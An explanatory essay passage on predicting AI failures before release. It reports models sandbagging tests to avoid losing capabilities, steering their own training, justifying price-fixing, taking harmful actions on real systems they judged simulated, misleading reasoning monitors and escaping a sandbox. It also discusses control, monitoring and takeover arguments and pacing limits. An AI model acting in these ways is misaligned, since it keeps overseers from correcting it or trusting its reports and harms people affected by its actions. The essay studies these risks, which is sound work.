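Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can act. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running programs and contacting other services. The files have changed by the time of the replay. Letting an unreleased model work on live systems could also cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another AI model to simulate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services. It could run many commands on the copied code and return the real results.

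The researchers used about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees for this test. A judge, GPT-5.4, saw one real and one simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time with a basic simulator and 49.5 percent of the time when the simulator had all the aids, close to the rate expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools' responses, and the researchers had tuned the simulator against this judge over several rounds, so a different judge might still notice a difference. A new model may also take steps that do not appear in the original conversation, which makes the record of that conversation less useful.

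OpenAI has since made such forecasts part of its releases. Its safety reports for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both include estimates from representative user conversations. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

### Public conversations instead of private ones

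Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can replay those in WildChat, a public dataset. It contains roughly one million conversations from 2023 and 2024, when people got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing what they wrote. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When two models were compared, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified the one that misbehaved less in 64 percent of cases, only a little better than chance.

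*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five OpenAI models. Ninety-five percent of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the true rate. When tested on conversations from WildChat, a public chat dataset, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the real rate, even though the models in the original conversations didn't do it. When the grader couldn't see the model's reasoning, as an outside auditor couldn't, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0.

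Errors were about 37 times larger for behaviour involving tools and long tasks than for the other categories. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent consisted of a single greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by how often a judge found something wrong with their replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes situations. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. The researchers don't know whether this means that the WildChat results reflect serious misbehaviour to some extent or that both methods mostly measure ordinary faults, such as made-up facts. The judge was an OpenAI model, so it may have favoured OpenAI's models.

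This was a useful replication with different conversations, but it came from the same company. An outsider can make forecasts with WildChat but needs the developer's private data to check them.

### What a replay leaves out

The new model writes only one reply in each replayed conversation, and the older model wrote all the earlier ones. A replay can therefore show how the new model responds to a user who is already distressed, but not whether 20 of its replies would have made that user more distressed. In preliminary experiments, simulating several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts. It may still improve forecasts of faults that build up slowly, even if it doesn't improve forecasts of the average rate of common faults.

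The conversations also reflect what users asked in the past. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week for the same model than between successive models, though OpenAI was also changing the model's standing instructions during those weeks. The researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations. Even those can't include what people will ask after a major news event, or once they discover that the new model can do something the old one couldn't.

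OpenAI estimates that the method could measure faults in these experiments down to a rate of about 1 in 200,000 messages. A fault at that rate would still occur 5,000 times in a billion messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying a larger share of risky conversations and correcting for that choice afterwards, much as Angell and colleagues correct for their unsafe models. This could reveal rarer failures without replaying billions of conversations, but only if some of the old conversations would trigger them. There may be no such conversations if a failure depends on a tool that the old model never had.

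## AI failures that a small release may not show

A replay tests one model in one conversation at a time. It can't show what happens when thousands of AI systems react to the same event, or how a model would act if nobody could correct it any more. A small release can go well because few systems are running or because people can still correct the model, and those conditions can change later.

### Waymo's cars in the dark, December 2025

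On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco put out traffic lights at major intersections. It affected 130,000 electricity customers at one point, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo driverless taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Occasionally a car also asks the company to confirm that its choice is safe. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the cars got past about 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power failure. But so many asked for confirmation at once that some had to wait. Waymo then told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive.

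Growth can make this failure more likely even if the number of staff grows too. Suppose that each car normally requests help once every five hours, and ten times as often during a power cut, and that one employee can answer 120 requests an hour. A trial fleet of 100 cars needs at least two employees on duty so that one can take a break. Together they can answer 240 requests an hour, which is enough for the 200 that come in during a power cut. A fleet of 1,000 cars normally makes 200 requests an hour, so six employees, who can answer 720, seem sufficient, but a power cut raises the number of requests to 2,000. The small fleet could handle the same power cut because it has more staff per car than it usually needs.

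Waiting robotaxis have also blocked other robotaxis, according to a post from Stanford CIS, a centre that studies law and the internet. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if the software and the remote staff handle each car separately.

Waymo said it had set up its confirmation checks during early deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet, which had more than 2,500 cars in several cities. It could probably have predicted the problem by measuring how often a few cars asked for help at dark traffic signals, then multiplying that rate by the size of the fleet to estimate demand in a citywide power cut. But someone would have had to think of that scenario, which ordinary driving would not suggest.

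The company responded with an update that alerts cars to regional power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but it also leaves more decisions to the cars' software, and any error in how the software decides is likely to be the same in every car.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Copies of one model share its faults, just as Germany's solar inverters shared the rule that would have switched them off together at 50.2 hertz. Using models from several companies helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models on two public sets of test questions and on a task matching CVs with jobs. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if both had chosen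 at random among three wrong options.

Some of this overlap is expected because many of the models in the sample are modified versions of a few originals, such as Llama and Qwen. But the larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this pattern continues, the variety of models on the market will give less protection against shared errors as the models improve.

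Shared errors weaken the common practice of checking one model with another. Suppose two models each get 10 percent of questions wrong, and a company accepts an answer only if both give it. If the models erred independently and chose at random among three wrong options, the company would accept a wrong answer to about 0.3 percent of questions. If instead the second model failed on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and gave the same wrong answer to 60 percent of those, the company would accept a wrong answer to 3 percent of questions. AI graders have the same weakness, because a grader may miss a mistake that it would have made itself.

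Kim and colleagues also looked at hiring, where shared errors can do harm that no single employer would notice. Suppose a screening model wrongly rejects 20 percent of qualified applicants, and each applicant applies to ten firms. If one firm tries the model, the people it rejects have nine other chances. If all ten firms use models with independent errors, about one qualified applicant in 10 million gets ten rejections. If all ten use the same model and it judges each CV the same way every time, 20 percent of qualified applicants get ten rejections. The error rate at each firm using a model is 20 percent in all three cases, so a trial at one firm would measure it correctly but would not show what happens to applicants when every firm has the same model.

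### Markets of AI agents

AI agents that interact with one another can fail in ways that a lone agent can't. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) presents a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to study this. Some agents act for customers and others for businesses. The customers' agents search for a business, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and then pay. The researchers invented the customers and businesses, so they can compare the deal each customer got with the best one available. Their experiments had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses.

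The best models came close to the ideal result when the search gave them a good list of businesses, but results got much worse as the market grew. All the models also tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave a fast reply an advantage of 10 to 30 times over a better offer. If two equally good businesses reply and a customer's agent is 10 times as likely to choose the first, the faster business gets 91 percent of the sales, or 97 percent if the agent is 30 times as likely to choose it.

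A staged rollout of selling agents in such a market would make the change look much better than it is. The first business to get an agent would reply before all its rivals and sell far more. Once every business had one, that advantage would disappear, and they would compete on speed, with little reason to improve their offers. This is interference, as in Airbnb's pricing trial. The models tested date from 2025 and newer ones may be less hasty, but the software is public, so anybody can repeat the test with them.

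*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Robotaxis that block one another are miscoordinating, since all of them would be better off if the jam cleared. Agents in conflict have opposing goals, and fighting over them may do serious harm to everyone. Colluding agents cooperate well, but against the interests of the people they are supposed to serve.

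Collusion is the hardest of these to find in a small trial, because an agent needs a partner. Anthropic reports that in a simulated business test, Claude Fable 5 found justifications for fixing prices, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. If only one shop in a town has such an agent, that agent has no other agent to fix prices with. The number of possible pairs also grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 1,000 agents form almost 500,000. If each pair has a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting to collude on any day, collusion would start about once every six years among ten agents and about five times a day among 1,000.

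Developers can test for some of these failures before release. Agents are easy to copy, so a company can run thousands of copies of its own model in a simulated market, whereas nobody can build a second power grid for testing. The simulation will still lack the agents that other companies release next year and the instructions that millions of customers will give them.

### The argument that nobody can rehearse the last step

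A different worry applies even to a single AI system. Its best-known version is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The argument has four premises:

1. An AI system could become capable enough to stop people from switching it off or retraining it.
2. Every test and every staged release before that point takes place while people can still correct the system.
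3. A system may behave well while people can correct it and differently once they can't.
4. Nobody can safely rehearse the change, because a realistic rehearsal would have to give the system the power to resist correction.

If all four are true, a long record of good behaviour is weak evidence about the step that matters most. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but they can't reach it after the launch, and some of the conditions it encounters in space will be new.

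The third premise is the most disputed, and it can be true in two ways. A system might wait to misbehave because it understands that its developers would retrain it if it did so now. It might also have no plan, because training rewards behaviour, and different aims can produce the same behaviour while a system has few options. More power gives the system new options, and its aims may then lead to actions that nobody saw in training. Yudkowsky and Soares think that today's methods give developers far too little control over these aims, and conclude that nobody should use those methods to build such a system.

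How much a trial reveals about a model's safety depends on whether an unsafe model would ever misbehave during it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model would misbehave once nobody could correct it. If such a model always behaves well until then, safe and unsafe models do equally well in the trial, so the chance is still 20 percent after a million tests. But if an unsafe model misbehaves once in 1,000 tests on average, and somebody notices, then 3,000 tests without misbehavior lower the chance to about 1.2 percent.

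### The case for gradual change

People who expect gradual progress think unsafe models will slip up, mostly while models are too weak to do great harm. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* treats very capable AI as a point on a continuous path and the current model as the best source of lessons for the next one. On this view, no step is the last step that the argument needs, because each model is only slightly more capable than the one before, and developers can use the old model and what they learned from it to monitor the new one. But OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models useful but "not definitive" for future ones.

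In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz objects that AI development has already had several sudden jumps and will have more. He also expects that many trends in model behavior would reverse if models became capable enough, perhaps gradually or perhaps suddenly.

Gradual progress doesn't rule out a sudden change. Cassandra's nodes slowed down smoothly as clusters grew, but they abruptly began to declare one another dead. The gradual view is therefore most convincing if developers can measure something that rises before the failure, such as how often a model considers evading correction.

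### What weaker models have revealed

Models sometimes take account of being corrected. Apollo Research reports in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* that GPT-5 sometimes deliberately did badly in tests to avoid losing capabilities. According to *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, models sometimes adjust their behavior because of how it will affect later versions in training, and sometimes describe those successors as future versions of themselves.

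Both sides can use these findings. They support the third premise, since a model that adjusts its behaviour to avoid being changed could also behave differently once nobody can change it. But they are also the kind of early warning that advocates of a gradual approach predicted. Researchers saw this behaviour in models that could not have resisted correction, and in some cases the models' output described it.

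This evidence will get weaker if reasoning becomes harder to read. OpenAI examined a model late in a long stretch of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. In some scenarios, the model reasoned so elaborately about how others would judge it that researchers struggled to say whether it thought it was in a test or in training. A model can also recognise a test but guess wrongly what the testers want, for example by assuming that an alignment test rewards obedience to dangerous instructions. Since models can make this mistake, and GPT-5.2 identified nearly all traditional tests as tests, neither good nor bad behaviour in a test is a simple guide to behaviour elsewhere.

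### Models that misjudged where they were

The most detailed evidence on how a model's view of its situation affects its actions comes from an assessment Anthropic published in September 2026. It covers four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions described the exercises as simulations with no internet access, but an outside partner had mistakenly left the internet connected.

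In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear signs that they were real. Anthropic first took these statements at face value and called the incidents closer to operational failures, but later changed its mind. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the rest of the task, were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system. Researchers also made the signs of reality clearer and restarted the model from points in the record. The model acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

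Other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. An internal research model concluded that it was on a replica of the whole internet. It then realised its mistake and stopped, but in most of the reruns it carried on.

The models stayed with their assigned tasks and never tried to hide what they had done, so they don't appear to have been waiting for an opportunity to misbehave. They behaved worst while treating the consequences as unreal, which is, if anything, the reverse of what Yudkowsky and Soares fear. The LessWrong essay suggests a simpler explanation, that a model may be able to describe an action's consequences without giving them much weight when it acts. Still, when researchers questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, it was more willing to admit possible harm if they told it that no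 outside observer would see its answer, which fits the third premise uncomfortably well.

Anthropic's earlier safety reports had described milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning, but the tests before release gave no warning that the problem was this severe. Anthropic had never set a security exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The failures were also detected slowly. A first search, through about 141,000 records, found three incidents but missed one from January, which was discovered in August. A later search of 481 million records found no others as bad.

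Anthropic has since rebuilt the situation as a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result can't show whether they would also act harmfully in a real system. To find out, researchers would need a simulation that the models can't recognise as one, and Anthropic calls building tests that represent real use an open research problem.

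Anthropic's monitors for reckless behaviour, which read the model's reasoning, would have caught at most three of the four incidents. They would have missed the one with Mythos 5, because its reasoning convinced the monitor, too, that nothing real was at stake. Reasoning that leads a model to a false conclusion can also mislead its overseers, and in the earlier calculation a slip lowers the risk only if somebody notices it. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did better in Anthropic's tests.

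### Limiting capability in steps

If a model's good behaviour is weak evidence about a more capable one, developers can make the steps in capability smaller or wait longer between them. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when developers create AI systems above a given level of capability. Unlike staged access, which limits who can use a model, pacing limits which models exist, including those that a company would otherwise use internally for months. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in the summer of 2026 asking the US government to support the tools that pacing would require.

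Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports Jakub Pachocki's proposal to use perplexity as the common measure. Developers would agree not to let a model's perplexity fall below a certain value until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, which it learns to do in pretraining, the first stage of training. A lower value means better prediction. The model's loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in eight has a loss of 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

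A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how much more capable than people AI may become. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve, with proof of adequate safeguards required before each step. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman and Brockman also said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from the isolated environment where it was being trained.

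In a December reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) welcomes the proposal and calls loss an excellent research tool, but thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives models' scores on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4o and the later o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5, because OpenAI had given o1 much more reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

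Kaplan also warns that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. In its September assessment, Anthropic is more cautious about Mythos 5, having found no definite root cause for the model's biased reasoning.

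Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an example of how a developer could game such a limit. A model that can never produce the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one. Since −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity on that text is also infinite, though the model could be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick at once, but subtler ones exist, and it may be unclear whether a change in training method is a trick at all. Larsen and colleagues would still adopt the limit, with an outside party to judge compliance, because a flawed standard can improve over time.

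### What builds up behind a limit

Larsen and colleagues worry more about overhang, the progress that researchers make during a limit but don't yet use. Suppose models normally gain one unit of ability a month, and a limit holds for a year while research continues at half speed. Six units of unused progress accumulate. When the limit ends, or a company breaks it, the next model could gain all six at once, though nobody has experience with a step larger than one. The result would be close to a big-bang cutover, even though the limit was meant to keep the steps small. Raising the limit gradually would avoid this. Restricting research into better training methods would also avoid it, but such a restriction is harder to check.

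Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit the share of a company's computing power that goes to making models more capable. In their example, this share falls from 64 to 19 percent, and the share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. An auditor would verify the figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They say a year is probably not enough.

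In that example, a company would have 2.7 times as much computing power for customers, so it could run about 2.7 times as many copies of its models at once. That change would give people longer to study each model, but it would also bring about shared errors, jams and collusion among agents sooner.

How long a slowdown should last depends on how hard the problem is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists the essay's principles, which include giving evaluators the same access as employees and setting a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very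 small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary and would pause AI research first to help bring one about.

### What should have to be true before the next step

OpenAI's leaders want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a better condition than a period of good behaviour. If an unsafe model would behave well anyway, another six months without trouble adds little evidence that it is safe, but better monitoring makes it more likely that somebody would notice a slip. Kaplan proposes tracking how well models can evade monitoring, along with their overall ability after training and how much they speed up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also thinks monitoring and AI's share of the development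 work deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

A model could deliberately do badly on a test of whether it can evade monitoring. GPT-5 deliberately did badly in some of Apollo's tests when a good result would have led to it losing capabilities. Developers can partly get round this by training a model to misbehave under certain conditions and asking a team that doesn't know the conditions to find them. If the team fails, the monitoring is clearly not good enough, but success doesn't prove that it is, because a fault that arose by itself may be harder to find than a planted one.

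Outsiders would also need to see the evidence. The evaluator METR had unusually wide access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, one of the quantities Kaplan wants to track. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. A rival deciding whether to respect a shared limit would have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of what supported them.

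None of these limits restricts how many AI systems act at once. After the San Francisco power cut, two automated-vehicle safety specialists, Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman, suggested such a rule for robotaxis, with additional permits required once a fleet passes a certain size. To get one, a company would have to show that it could cope with a large-scale failure. Showing this for confirmation requests at dark traffic lights would require little more than the rate of requests per car, the number of cars and the number of people on duty to answer.
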